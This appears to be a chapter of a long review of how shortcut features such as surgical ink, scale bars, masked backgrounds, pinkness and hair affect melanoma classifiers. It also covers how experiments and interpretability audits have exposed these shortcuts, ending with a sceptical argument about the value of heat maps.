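Winkler, Sies and colleagues in Heidelberg ran the controlled test and reported it in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021). They tested Moleanalyzer pro, the FotoFinder program in which the Heidelberg department had already found the ink problem. FotoFinder had used more than 150,000 images to train the version they tested.

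They used dermoscopic images of 107 nevi and 23 melanomas, the same numbers as before. They left one set of 130 images plain and made six more sets by digitally adding scale bars, using a different design for each set. The designs came from various manufacturers. This gave them 910 images of the same 130 lesions.

Four of the six bar designs reduced specificity drastically, while the other two did not change it significantly. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of lesions.

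| | No scale bar | With scale bars |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas called malignant (sensitivity) | 20 of 23 (87.0%) | 20 to 22 of 23, over all six designs |
| Nevi called benign (specificity) | 94 of 107 (87.9%) | 0 to 47 of 107, with the four designs that reduced it |
| AUC | 95.3% | 52.0% and 84.8%, with the two designs that significantly reduced it |

Without a bar, the program raised 13 false alarms. With any of the four harmful designs, it raised at least 60. With the worst, it called every nevus malignant, so its verdict hardly depended on the lesion and was close to useless. It still never caught more than 22 of the 23 melanomas. The effect was larger than in the ink study.

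At least two designs sharply reduced specificity without significantly reducing the AUC, so a researcher who looked only at the AUC could have concluded that both were harmless.

The experiment measured the effect of changing one thing in the image, a measurement the Stanford remark lacked. It does not confirm the remark, because almost everything else was different. Winkler and colleagues tested another company's network, trained on other images, and used printed-looking scales on dermoscopic pictures. Novoa was talking about school rulers in a collection of mostly ordinary photographs. The 2021 result makes it more believable that a ruler could have misled the Stanford network, but does not show how often it did.

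It is also unclear whether the commercial program had learned to associate scales with melanoma. If it had learned to associate rulers in general with melanoma, one would expect all six designs to raise the number of false alarms. It may have learned the association only for particular designs that were common beside melanomas in its training images. Or some of the designs may have been absent from those images, and the unfamiliar pattern of dark lines may have caused the errors. Either could explain the false alarms, but only the first would be a shortcut. Determining which occurred would require a count of the scale bars in FotoFinder's training images.

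Winkler and colleagues recommended keeping scale bars out of images meant for a neural network unless its developers have taken specific measures against the bars' effect. Doctors can still meet the International Skin Imaging Collaboration's request for a scale by storing it in the image file's metadata instead of drawing it on the picture.

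## Classifiers tested with the lesion hidden

To test a classifier with the lesion hidden, researchers only have to know where the lesion is. They don't have to suspect a particular shortcut first, as the Heidelberg doctors did with ink and later scale bars. Bissoto and colleagues at the University of Campinas in Brazil released an experiment of this kind in April 2019, four months before the ink study appeared. They blacked out the lesion and most of the surrounding image, and their networks still distinguished melanomas from benign lesions much better than chance.

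No other result is stronger evidence that systematic experiments exposed the shortcuts, because the group compared only test scores and did not look inside a network. But the result supports a narrower conclusion than it first seems to.

### Four versions of every image

The group took 2,594 dermoscopic images from the ISIC Archive that the organisers of a 2018 contest had annotated in detail. They took another 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching resource for doctors. Both sets contain melanomas and two kinds of harmless growth, nevi and seborrheic keratoses.

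They shrank the images to 299 by 299 pixels and prepared four versions of each, removing more of the signs that dermatologists use at every step:

1. The whole image, unchanged.
2. The lesion blacked out along its outline. Its colours and internal structures disappear, but the black silhouette still shows its shape and size.
3. A black rectangle over the lesion, just big enough to cover it. This hides an irregular border, though the rectangle still gives a good idea of the lesion's size.
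4. A black box of at least 250 by 250 pixels, centred on the lesion. It covers about 70% of the picture and should hide the diameter too.

The ISIC images came with outlines of the lesions. The Atlas had none, so the group used a segmentation program to draw them.

They trained a separate network for each version and tested it on images masked in the same way. In one experiment, they trained on 70% of the ISIC images and tested on the other 30%, repeating this with ten random splits. In a harder experiment, they trained on all the ISIC images and tested on the Atlas. The table gives the average AUCs.

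| | Trained and tested on ISIC | Trained on ISIC, tested on the Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| Lesion blacked out | 77.3% | 72.3% |
| Box over the lesion | 77.1% | 71.3% |
| Box over about 70% of the image | 71.1% | 71.5% |

Results varied by one or two percentage points between runs, so the gap between 77.3% and 77.1% is too small to be meaningful, but the fall to 71.1% is probably real.

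As a check, Bissoto and colleagues also trained and tested a network on completely black images, and its AUC was 50%. A network that receives the same picture every time gives the same score every time, so every melanoma ties with every benign lesion. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is 50% whatever the proportion of melanomas. The check therefore provides little information about skin, but it would have revealed a mistake in the procedure that let the labels leak in some other way.

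The group blamed bias in the collections, probably from artifacts. They thought it unlikely that the edges of the pictures contained real medical information, because none of the standard melanoma checklists uses anything there.

There was other evidence that the networks were learning the wrong things. Networks trained on maps of five dermoscopic structures, such as streaks and globules, instead of photographs did worse than networks that saw only the surrounding skin. Adding the maps to the whole photographs did not help. This would be odd if the networks read lesions as dermatologists do, but the maps showed only where a structure was, and dermatologists also consider whether it looks regular. Hiding the lesion made little difference to the score on the Atlas lesions that are hardest to diagnose. The networks may have been relying on artifacts for those cases even when the lesion was visible,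 or may never have learned to diagnose difficult lesions.

### A different network for every mask

Each score in the table belongs to a different network. The one that scored 71.1% was trained with the lesion hidden, so it could learn only from the edges of the picture. The one that scored 86.3% was trained with the lesion visible and may have made little use of the edges. The experiment shows that the edges contain information about the diagnosis, but not that an ordinary classifier uses it. Bissoto and colleagues took their results as a sign that bias inflates the scores of skin classifiers in general. That is plausible, but it needs to be tested on a classifier trained in the normal way.

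Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) filled this gap for chest X-rays in *Mask of truth*. They trained networks on whole X-rays, then tested them on X-rays with the lungs removed and on X-rays with only the lungs left. For all five conditions, the networks did better without the lungs than with only the lungs. This is more worrying than a high score from a network trained on images without lungs, because these were ordinary networks. However, their training included no blacked-out X-rays, and unfamiliar images can produce strange scores. Retraining on masked images, as the Campinas group did, avoids that problem but means studying a different network.

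Sourget and colleagues also asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read some of the masked X-rays. With the lungs hidden, the resident found only 2 of 35 cases, and one of those was an enlarged heart that was still visible. So the masked images probably showed few signs of disease that a doctor would recognise. Bissoto and colleagues relied on the checklists instead of showing their masked images to dermatologists.

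The most direct evidence on ordinary melanoma classifiers comes from the opposite experiment, which keeps the lesion and changes everything around it. In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) trained a network to recognise melanoma in dermoscopic images from HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 images, most of them of light skin. They then placed 150 lesions on artificial skin backgrounds in six tones, from very light to very dark. The network's classification changed for 19.8% of the 900 combinations. One benign lesion's melanoma score rose from 0.46 to 0.90 when only the background became darker.

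This network's classifications clearly depended on more than the lesion. But the artificial skin may have disrupted them, much as a blacked-out lung might. Changing the skin also changes its contrast with the lesion, which can be a legitimate cue. According to *The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2020), earlier work had found that a lesion's colour relative to the surrounding skin was an important feature for classification. Attia and Mukherjee varied only the skin in this test, so it can't show whether rulers or dark corners affected the network.

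### What the box gives away

Bissoto and colleagues used the 250-pixel box to hide the lesion's size, but they kept a larger box for any lesion that didn't fit inside it. There may not have been many of these, since such a lesion fills more than 80% of the width or height of the frame, but a network could still recognise them by their boxes. The position of the box also showed where the lesion was. If the lesion was off-centre, part of the box fell outside the picture and more skin was visible on the other side.

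The eye photographs in *Mask of truth* show that the size of a mask can reveal the diagnosis. Sourget and colleagues trained a network to detect glaucoma from images showing only the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. When they slightly enlarged the visible area for only one of the two classes, healthy or glaucoma, the AUC rose to 100%. In a skin collection, such a size difference occurs naturally because melanomas tend to be bigger than benign lesions.

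A follow-up from Campinas makes it possible to estimate how much the boxes revealed. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) averaged all the training images, pixel by pixel, into a single picture. They replaced everything outside the lesion with this picture in both the training and test images, then repeated the 2019 experiments with the same type of network and the same splits. The table shows each AUC with the real background and with the average one.

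| | What still differs between images with the average background | ISIC only | ISIC to Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion visible | The lesion | 86.3% → 81.5% | 83.5% → 77.1% |
| Lesion blacked out | Its silhouette | 77.3% → 72.7% | 72.3% → 69.0% |
| Box over the lesion | Size, proportions and position of the box | 77.1% → 67.0% | 71.3% → 67.2% |
| Box over about 70% | Position of the box, and its size for the largest lesions | 71.1% → 59.8% | 71.5% → 64.1% |

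On ISIC, the score with the 70% box fell by more than 11 points, the largest drop in the table, so the real background had contributed a good deal to the 2019 result. The networks still scored 59.8%, well above chance, and since the pictures were now identical outside the box, that advantage must have come from the box itself. The box therefore carried more information about the lesion than the 2019 paper allowed for, and later accounts have tended to omit this. Attia and Mukherjee, for instance, write that the signal in the 2019 experiment lay entirely outside the lesion.

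The box seems to matter even more in the test on the Atlas. With the average background, the AUC was still 64.1%, so the networks kept about two-thirds of their original margin over guessing. This proportion is only a rough guide, because the background and the box may have given the networks some of the same information. In 2019, the group had suggested that the networks did well on the Atlas because the two collections shared the same bias. Lesion size is a less worrying explanation for part of that success, since melanomas tend to be large no matter who photographs them.

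In the top row of the table, a network that saw the lesion without its real surroundings scored 81.5% on ISIC, higher than any network that saw the surroundings without the lesion. So the networks did learn something from the lesions. The evidence is mixed on whether the background is worth keeping. *The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation* found that removing it made classification significantly worse, but cites other studies in which removing it helped.

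### The comparison with dermatologists

Bissoto and colleagues say in the abstract of their 2019 paper that a network with no information about the lesion beat a benchmark based on dermatologists. The benchmark is an AUC of 67%, from a questionnaire in which 157 German dermatologists judged 100 images from the ISIC Archive, 20 of melanomas and 80 of nevi. Bissoto and colleagues tested the networks on different images, which included seborrheic keratoses. The networks had also trained on thousands of labelled images, which in the ISIC experiment came from the same collection as the test images.

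The comparison is weakest for the Atlas, as the group's own figures show. They applied the 7-point checklist, a standard method that gives points for dermoscopic structures, to the scores recorded in the Atlas and got an AUC of 91.7%. The group attributed the large gap between this and the dermatologists' 67% to the Atlas being a teaching collection, with many cases probably chosen as clear examples. If so, scores on the Atlas should not be compared with scores on a random sample from ISIC.

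In the average-background test on ISIC, a network shown pictures that differed only in the size and position of a black rectangle scored 67.0%, the same as the dermatologists. Dermatologists can learn more than that from a mole, which makes the comparison even stranger. The comparison isn't necessary to make the case against the networks, because 71.1% is already far above 50%.

### Signs of disease in the surrounding skin

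By 2020, the Campinas group was less sure that the edges of the pictures held no medical information. Bissoto and colleagues wrote that the skin around a lesion might provide legitimate context for the diagnosis.

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues studied a network that chose between seven diagnoses, including actinic keratosis, a growth caused by years of ultraviolet light. Heat maps suggested that the network relied more on the background when it predicted actinic keratosis than when it predicted the other diagnoses. The researchers thought it might be detecting sun damage, which is always present in the skin around an actinic keratosis but not necessarily around other lesions.

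To test the idea, the researchers taught medical students to look for sun damage in the background. Afterward, the share of pigmented actinic keratoses that the students diagnosed correctly rose from 32.5% to 47.3%, and the share of correct answers across all seven diagnoses rose from 55.2% to 59.1%. The improvement shows that the clue is medically useful, but it does not prove that the network was using sun damage rather than something else in the background.

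In *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler recall that they already knew AI was much better than experts at recognising these lesions and wondered why. By their account, the idea that people might be overlooking something seemingly irrelevant came from a reference a reviewer had suggested, not from the heat maps. They do not name the reference, though their paper cites the 2019 Campinas study in its discussion of background attention.

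None of this explains the 71.1% directly, because the Campinas images did not include actinic keratoses. But sun damage and melanoma risk both increase with age. A network that could estimate a patient's age from a strip of skin would have a clue that most doctors would accept, since they consider age themselves. The hidden-lesion test does not distinguish such a clue from a ruler. Researchers could separate the two by testing dermatologists on the masked images, or by giving a network the patients' ages and measuring how much the edges of the images still improve its predictions.

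Some researchers have found it encouraging when a classifier scores well with the lesion hidden. *The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation* describes an earlier study as proposing a method for classifying lesions from the background alone, and calls the method's AUC of 77.4% acceptable compared with chance. The AUC alone is not enough to tell whether this interpretation is right.

### Looking for the cause

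Even if everything the networks learned from the edges were illegitimate, the researchers could not tell from the AUC whether it came from a familiar artifact or from camera differences too slight for a person to notice. The Heidelberg group had changed only the ink, but these researchers removed the lesion and left dozens of other things in place.

The test may also underestimate how much classifiers rely on ink and rulers. Both are usually close to the lesion, so a box over 70% of the picture will often cover them. It may not cover them completely, because in 2020 the group found that networks trained to detect rulers or ink could often do so with 90% of an ISIC image hidden. But when an artifact lies across the lesion, the box hides both, and the test could miss even a heavy reliance on that artifact.

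In 2019 Bissoto and colleagues left the causes for later. When they returned to the question, they had trouble with heat maps and instead compared images by their features, the long list of numbers into which a network converts each picture before it gives a verdict. If two pictures have the features *a* and *b*, the distance between them is

*d* = √((*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)² + …)

A small distance means the network treats the pictures as similar. The group picked several images with obvious artifacts, found the nearest neighbours of each, and looked at what they had in common.

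The network trained on whole images seemed to respond to oval outlines, whether these came from dark corners, gel bubbles, ink or the border of a large lesion, so the neighbours did not simply share an artifact. The networks trained with boxes sorted the images much more by the size and position of the lesion, and large lesions no longer appeared among small ones. One of them still grouped together photographs that had contained coloured patches stuck to the skin, although the average background had erased the patches. The researchers attributed this to their position on the left of the picture. Clinicians presumably framed the photograph differently when they had to fit a patch in, so the position of the box could still indicate that a patch had been there.

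This agrees well with the average-background scores, which also point to size and position. But the group called the method qualitative and chose the starting images by hand, and two pictures can have similar features in a network for reasons that hardly affect its classification. The method is also a simple way of looking inside the model. After the experiment showed that something was wrong, the group examined the network's features to find out what.

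Size is hard to dismiss as a shortcut because it is relevant to the diagnosis. However, Bissoto and colleagues point out that no guideline keeps lesion sizes comparable between photographs. A lesion that fills the frame may be large, or the clinician may have zoomed in because it looked worrying. The network cannot tell these cases apart unless the picture includes a scale.

### Models that answer in words

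More recent models take in text as well as images and can write out a diagnosis or decline to give one. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, 200 images with the lesion masked. It should have declined every time, but it gave a diagnosis in 88% of cases, typically basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. In one example it also described features that supported this diagnosis, though no lesion was visible.

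This is almost the opposite of the 2019 result. The Campinas networks found real information in the edges of the picture, while MedGemma mostly seems to have defaulted to one answer. A model that always answers "basal cell carcinoma" would have an AUC of 50%, so a test that reported only the AUC would find nothing suspicious in the background. MedGemma also gave this answer too often when the lesion was visible, diagnosing nearly all cases of lupus, an autoimmune disease, as basal cell carcinoma.

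Wang and colleagues prompted the model to describe the lesion before naming a disease, which raised the share of masked images it declined to diagnose from 12% to 72%. The same prompt made it more accurate on intact images, so the prompt had not simply made it decline more images of every kind.

The black-image check is also more important for these models. A network that receives only a black picture has to score 50%, but a model that also receives a question can often guess the answer from the wording. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested leading models on sets of image questions without the images. For every model on every question set, the accuracy without images was greater than the extra accuracy gained from seeing them. If such a model does well with the lesion hidden, researchers should repeat the questions with no image before they attribute the result to anything in the background.

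## The case for interpretability: what its tools have found in skin classifiers

The Campinas group could tell from the AUC that something outside the lesion predicted the diagnosis, but not what it was. Developers of interpretability tools argue that examining the trained network is the way to find out. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) consider it hopeless to search a modern training set by hand for odd images, because there are too many. But the network has already been trained on all of them, and its weights contain whatever patterns it learned. By analyzing the network, researchers could, in principle, find an artifact that nobody had thought to test for in an experiment.

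On this view, heat maps contributed little to the ink and ruler findings because nobody used them systematically. The Heidelberg group made its maps after it suspected ink, and the Stanford group published only nine. DeGrave (2024) makes the same complaint in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* about programs for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, whose developers published between one and three heat maps each. Such a small number of maps is unlikely to expose a fault. Several groups have since examined skin classifiers much more thoroughly.

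### Adding up heat maps over a whole collection

A heat map explains one picture at a time, and a person has to interpret it. *Global Saliency* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, October 2019) turned heat maps into a measurement. The team, at the University of California, San Francisco, used 12,563 ordinary photographs of skin lesions in seven diagnostic categories. About two-thirds of the photographs contained ink.

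They first trained a separate network to mark every inked pixel. Then they made a heat map for each image in the validation set and averaged its values over the inked pixels only:

*m* = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *gₙ*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of inked pixels and each *g* is the importance of one of them. Averaging *m* over all the images with a given diagnosis shows how much the ink matters for that diagnosis. Many heat maps can't be usefully averaged this way because their values are only comparable within one image. In one of the two kinds the group used, the values add up to roughly the network's confidence, so they are roughly comparable across images.

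Pfau and colleagues had to choose which artifact to mark before they could start, so their method did not discover the ink. They also cite the Heidelberg study, which had appeared two months earlier. But they did learn that the network put the most emphasis on ink in images of melanoma, and possibly also of nevi and seborrheic keratoses. The frequency of ink in the training images would not have predicted this. Ink appeared beside 58% of the melanomas and 48% of the nevi, but also beside 74% of the basal cell carcinomas and 76% of the actinic keratoses. If the network had only learned which diagnoses go with ink, it should have counted ink towards the last two. By a process of elimination, the group suggested that the network may respond to ink as if it were skin pigment, and said this needed further experiments.

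The error pattern supports part of this account. When the group included images with more and more emphasis on ink, accuracy rose for melanomas and seborrheic keratoses and fell for everything else, as one would expect if the network treated ink as a sign of those two conditions.

The group came closest to an intervention test when it erased everything in the images except the ink. The network still gave the same diagnosis for 52% of them. The group had also trained a second network on images in which ink was equally common for every diagnosis. On the erased images, this network switched to the catch-all category "other" 79% of the time, which is a more sensible response to a picture with no lesion. But erasing nearly the whole picture is a drastic change. The Heidelberg photographs are much better evidence that ink changes a diagnosis, because only the ink differed between them.

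Heat maps can highlight rulers too. In 2026, Attia and Mukherjee were using them to separate lesions from their backgrounds, and the maps repeatedly highlighted a ruler in the upper right corner of HAM10000 images. The two researchers already knew that rulers were a problem in skin-image collections. They attributed the bright patch to their heat-map method, which responds strongly to sharp edges, so the patch is weak evidence that the classifier relied on the ruler.

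### Sorting heat maps into groups

Pfau and colleagues had to name the artifact first, whereas Anders and colleagues wanted a search that could start without one. The "Clever Hans" of their title was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was really reading its questioner's body language. Their search extends an earlier method called spectral relevance analysis and deals with one class of images at a time:

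1. Make a heat map for every image in the class. The program passes the network's score backwards through the layers, dividing it at each neuron among the inputs that contributed to it, until every pixel has a share.
2. Link each heat map to the few others it most resembles, and use the links to plot the maps as points, with similar maps close together.
3. Divide the points into clusters and calculate how cleanly the clusters separate.
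4. Look at the images in the most isolated clusters and decide whether they share something irrelevant.

Suppose a network recognises most garbage trucks by their shape but some by a watermark on the photograph. The heat maps for the watermarked pictures will differ from the others and form their own cluster.

Anders and colleagues found exactly this in ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs. They also found a network that used mannequin heads to recognise stoles, and a cluster of laptop images that all showed the same computer-drawn lid. They describe some of these strategies as unexpected, and the method did not require anyone to guess them beforehand. This is the best evidence that clustering can lead to a discovery, though it comes from outside medicine.

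The results also show why a cluster needs checking. When the group added a jigsaw pattern from one cluster to other images, the network's accuracy fell sharply. Adding the garbage-truck watermark barely changed its accuracy, even though the heat maps had highlighted the watermark. The search can also miss a shortcut. In a trial with coloured digits, one network often mistook digits for the class it had learned to associate with their colour, but its heat maps did not form separate clusters.

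For skin lesions, the group studied the coloured patches that appear beside some of the nevi in the ISIC images. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) traces these patches to a study of moles in children. They were probably not first found through clustering. Anders and colleagues introduce them as a known problem, though elsewhere they include them in a list of artifacts "known (and in this paper discovered)" to occur in popular datasets. Other researchers also knew about the patches. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) notes that Rieger and colleagues had released a version of the data with every patch outlined by 2020. The patches are also large and brightly coloured, so anyone who scrolls through the nevi is likely to see them.

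Anders and colleagues added a measurement of the patches' effect. They compared the network's internal features for images with and without patches and found the direction that best separated the two, known as a concept activation vector. When they added this direction to the features of every image, the average probability the network gave "nevus" rose from 0.51 to 0.94. Filtering the direction out brought it back to 0.52.

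The group changed the network's features, not the photographs, so this is not quite an intervention test. The direction could also include other things that photographs with patches share, such as young skin, though heat maps suggested that in a deep layer the direction matched the patches closely. If so, this shortcut is more dangerous than the ink shortcut, because it could make a melanoma look benign.

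### Redrawing the picture until the verdict changes

Clustering still depends on heat maps, which can only mark locations in an image. Su-In Lee, who co-led the audit that DeGrave describes, makes this objection in *More than skin deep*, an article from the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school. She says heat maps are good enough for many purposes, but the signs that matter in dermatology overlap and show up as textures and tones. If an entire photograph is slightly too pink, the map has no particular spot to highlight.

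The audit team asked a different question: how would this photograph have to change for the classifier to reverse its verdict? They answered it in four steps:

1. Train a generator alongside the classifier. It learns to redraw a photograph so that the classifier's score moves in a chosen direction, while the result still looks realistic and resembles the original.
2. Use it to make two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier calls benign and one that it calls malignant.
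3. Show the pairs to two dermatologists in random order, without telling them which version is which. Each says which picture looks more like melanoma and describes the differences in free text.
4. Count how often each difference comes up, and whether it usually appears in the benign or the malignant version.

An earlier version of the generator sometimes changed features that the classifier did not use but that often appeared alongside features it did use. The team modified the generator to prevent this, because otherwise the dermatologists would have attributed the classifier's decisions to the wrong features.

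The audit covered five classifiers. Two came from the phone apps Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. A third, ModelDerm, was an academic program, and a fourth was modeled on the winner of a 2020 competition. The fifth, DeepDerm, reproduced the 2017 Stanford network and was trained on the same images. The dermatologists gave thousands of responses about dermoscopic images from ISIC and ordinary photographs from the Fitzpatrick17k collection.

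Most of what they noticed was reassuring. For every classifier, the most common difference was how dark the lesion's pigment was, and a darker lesion usually got a more malignant rating, as it would from a dermatologist. But they also often described changes in the surrounding skin, especially in its hair and pinkness.

The audit is the strongest case for interpretability in skin classifiers because the dermatologists had no list to choose from, so they could report something that neither they nor the developers had thought to look for.

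To test pinkness directly, the team then shifted the colour of 20,260 ISIC images by controlled amounts, changing nothing else, and ran all five classifiers again. DeepDerm gave pinker images lower malignancy scores, by as much as 0.17 on average, while Scanoma gave them higher scores. Both effects were in the direction expected from the dermatologists' descriptions. DeGrave attributes the pinkness to lighting or the camera's colour balance, so a change in a clinic's lighting or camera settings could change its patients' scores.

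The evidence about hair is weaker. DeGrave says existing editing methods could not reliably change most of the other attributes one at a time, so the hair finding rests mainly on the generated images and what the dermatologists wrote about them. The finding also varied by image type. The extra hair was usually in the benign version of dermoscopic images, but sometimes in the malignant version of ordinary photographs. Roxana Daneshjou, a Stanford dermatologist and one of the audit's senior authors, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a training set might happen to contain many melanomas on hairy skin. That would explain only the pattern in ordinary photographs. DeGrave suggests that a classifier might use hair as a clue to where on the body the lesion is.

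Engineers had also long treated hair as a nuisance, and the Campinas group already suspected it as a source of bias. Pinkness is more plausibly a new finding, though people had worried about lighting in general. The Stanford group had expected its large training set to handle variation in lighting, but the audit suggests that it did not, at least for the reproduction.

DeepDerm had learned from the same photographs, so auditing it was also a way to check the Stanford remark about rulers. Neither rulers nor ink is among the ten highest-ranked differences across the five classifiers, for either kind of image. DeepDerm could still rely on either one, because the ranking combines all five classifiers and the audit used different test images from the Stanford group's. DeGrave also warns that the method provides little information about features that are rare in the test images, and that a generator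 may be better at making some changes than others. Making skin pinker is presumably easier for it than drawing a convincing ruler. The team had a similar problem with brightness, because the results of follow-up tests depended on how they altered the image.

### Audits of neurons and named concepts

More recent audits try to label the parts of a network. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, examined a network that they had trained on ISIC 2019 images to separate melanomas from everything else. For each of the 512 neurons in its second-to-last layer, they collected the pieces of images that activated it most strongly. A second model, which had learned to match skin images with text, converted these pieces into vectors, and the group averaged them into a single vector *x*. The same model converted written descriptions,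 such as "ruler" or "blue-white veil", into vectors *y*. The match between a neuron and a description is

*s* = (*x* · *y*) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖)

which is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The group also estimated how much each neuron contributed to the verdict. They did this with a technique from *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), which includes a similar exercise: finding medically irrelevant concepts in an ISIC 2019 network, then testing how the network reacts to them.

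Dreyer and colleagues took their list of suspicious concepts from earlier papers. It included hair, coloured patches, red skin, rulers, dark corners and ink. They found one neuron each for scale bars, blue patches and red skin, all of which were on the list. The scale-bar neuron counted slightly more towards melanoma, which agrees with what the Stanford developers said about rulers. The audit located some familiar artifacts in this network and showed that the network used them, but it did not add any new artifacts to the list.

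They then tested the network by pasting rulers and patches from real photographs into clean ones and tinting other images red. When they switched off the 40 neurons they had labelled as artifacts, the network remained nearly as sensitive to the artifacts as before, and a red tint still reduced its accuracy on non-melanomas by more than 20%. Other neurons must have carried much of the same information. Retraining the network on images with artifacts added at random worked much better than switching off the labelled neurons.

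SemanticLens can still reveal something unexpected. If a neuron matches none of the descriptions, a person can look at the images that activate it. In a network trained on ImageNet, this revealed that palm trees and watermarks counted towards "ox". The same check could reveal a new artifact in a skin classifier, but only if somebody examines the unmatched neurons.

Red skin also appeared in *From What to How* (2025), which analyzed a model that links skin images to text. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal features as a combination of a few active components, in the hope that each component will correspond to something a person can name. They trained a simple melanoma classifier on the model's features and ranked the components by influence. Two of the most influential components responded to a red or pink background.

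They tested this by making the images redder. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%, so the tint was pushing predictions towards "not melanoma". In the SemanticLens test, a red tint had the opposite effect, making non-melanomas harder to classify. This is surprising because that network had a red-skin neuron that counted towards "other". One possible reason is that tinting the whole image also reddens the lesion, where redness may mean something different. The studies also used different models, and pinkness did not have the same effect on all five models in DeGrave's audit. Colour affected the predictions in all three studies, but a developer would have to test each model to learn in which direction.

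Two papers from 2026 test the tools on networks where the researchers already know which shortcuts the network could have learned. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) added a picture of a microscope lens to ISIC images and trained ten networks, varying how strongly the lens was paired with melanoma. One network never saw the lens in training, so it could not have learned to use it. Concept activation vectors still rated the lens as important for that network. So did linear probes, which measure how easily a concept can be read from a network's features. Both results reflected the images the researchers used for the audit, in which the lens often appeared beside melanomas.

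Their own method, ICON, calculates how much of the variation in a network's features each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. The lens explained less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers of the network trained without it, and up to 43% in the others. ICON also reports the share of the variation that none of the supplied concepts explains. A large share may mean that an artifact is missing from the list, but it does not show which one.

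Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, did something similar for medical signs. They trained 16 classifiers to recognise one known feature each, such as the pigment network. Concept activation vectors identified the right feature for 11 of them. A generator with a separate control for each feature did so for all 16, although it had failed an earlier test with a pass mark the group had set in advance.

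Rahman and colleagues also ran the generator on 18 classifiers trained with shuffled labels, which had nothing real to learn. Statistically significant effects appeared there too, so significance alone is not enough to trust such an audit. The pigmentation control stood out because turning it up raised the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers trained on one ISIC collection and all 6 trained on HAM10000. This fits DeGrave's finding about darker pigment, although the control also changed other features, especially the blue-white veil. They did not test artifacts such as ink.

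### Which artifacts the tools found first

The table covers artifacts that occur naturally in skin photographs. It leaves out the ones that researchers planted.

| Study | Artifact | Had people already suspected it? | Intervention test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfau and colleagues | Ink | Yes, from the Heidelberg study | Partial: they erased everything but the ink |
| Anders and colleagues | Coloured patches | Yes, by their own account | Partial: they changed the network's features, not the images |
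| DeGrave | Pinkness of the skin | Only as part of a general worry about lighting | Yes: the team shifted the colour of 20,260 images |
| DeGrave | Hair | Yes, as a nuisance and a possible source of bias | Generated images only |
| Dreyer and colleagues | Scale bars, coloured patches, red skin | Yes, from earlier papers | Yes: they pasted in objects and added a tint |
| *From What to How* | Red or pink background | Yes, in other skin classifiers | Yes: they made the images redder |

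Pinkness is the only artifact here that a tool plausibly found first and an intervention test then confirmed. *From What to How* also deserves some credit, because it ranked the components by influence and colour came out near the top. In the other studies, researchers either used the tools to examine artifacts that were already suspected or found a familiar one. Those results are still useful because they show which diagnoses an artifact affects and how strongly a particular network depends on it, and a developer needs to know both to fix the problem.

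Ink and rulers are both on the list of artifacts that people found before the tools did. DeGrave, who has as much reason as anyone to credit interpretability, writes that researchers discovered the ink problem by comparing a program's outputs before and after marking the skin. But the tools were at a disadvantage, because both findings were already in print by October 2019, the date of the first systematic search in the table. No one can say whether an earlier search would have found either shortcut on its own.

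The kind of artifact probably mattered too. A purple line or a ruler is easy to see, and a dermatologist knows why it is there. But a slight pink cast can easily go unnoticed in any single photograph, and most doctors would not think it could change a diagnosis.

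## Whether interpretability tools can find a shortcut nobody suspects

Supporters of interpretability tools think one could have found the ink and ruler shortcuts if somebody had searched early enough. Sceptics reply that heat maps mostly confirm existing suspicions. If the sceptics are right, the Heidelberg group would have gained little by using heat maps at the start of its work rather than at the end.

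### The sceptical argument

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on interpretability, made the sceptical case in a 2023 series of posts on the forum LessWrong. It applies to any method that rates the parts of an input by importance, which for photographs means heat maps. The argument has three premises:

1. A heat map shows where in one picture the network is sensitive, but not what it is about that area that matters, or why.
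2. A person therefore has to look at the bright area and recognise that it should not matter.
3. Anyone who can do that could have found the problem without the map, by looking at test images next to the network's scores and noticing which features go with which results.

If a map is bright over a purple line, the network might be responding to the colour, the sharp edge or the skin that the line hides. Somebody still has to know that surgical ink has no bearing on the diagnosis. The Heidelberg clinicians knew this, and they became suspicious without a map, by comparing scores for nearly unchanged moles. The ink case therefore fits the argument well.

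In *EIS II*, a post in the same series, Casper tells a parable based on a real error from 2015, when Google's image software labelled photographs of black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice works hard to find which neurons are responsible, but a fix based on her theory makes the network label many gorillas as human. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training images, sees that very few show black people, and suggests adding more, which mostly solves the problem. The ending is invented. A reader commented that Google's actual remedy, at least as of 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla.

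Casper also treats interpretability tools as interchangeable with every other way of learning about a model, including checking a test score or looking at the data. By that standard, drawing on a patient's skin and rerunning the program would also count as interpretability, so the dispute over credit only makes sense if the word has a narrower meaning.

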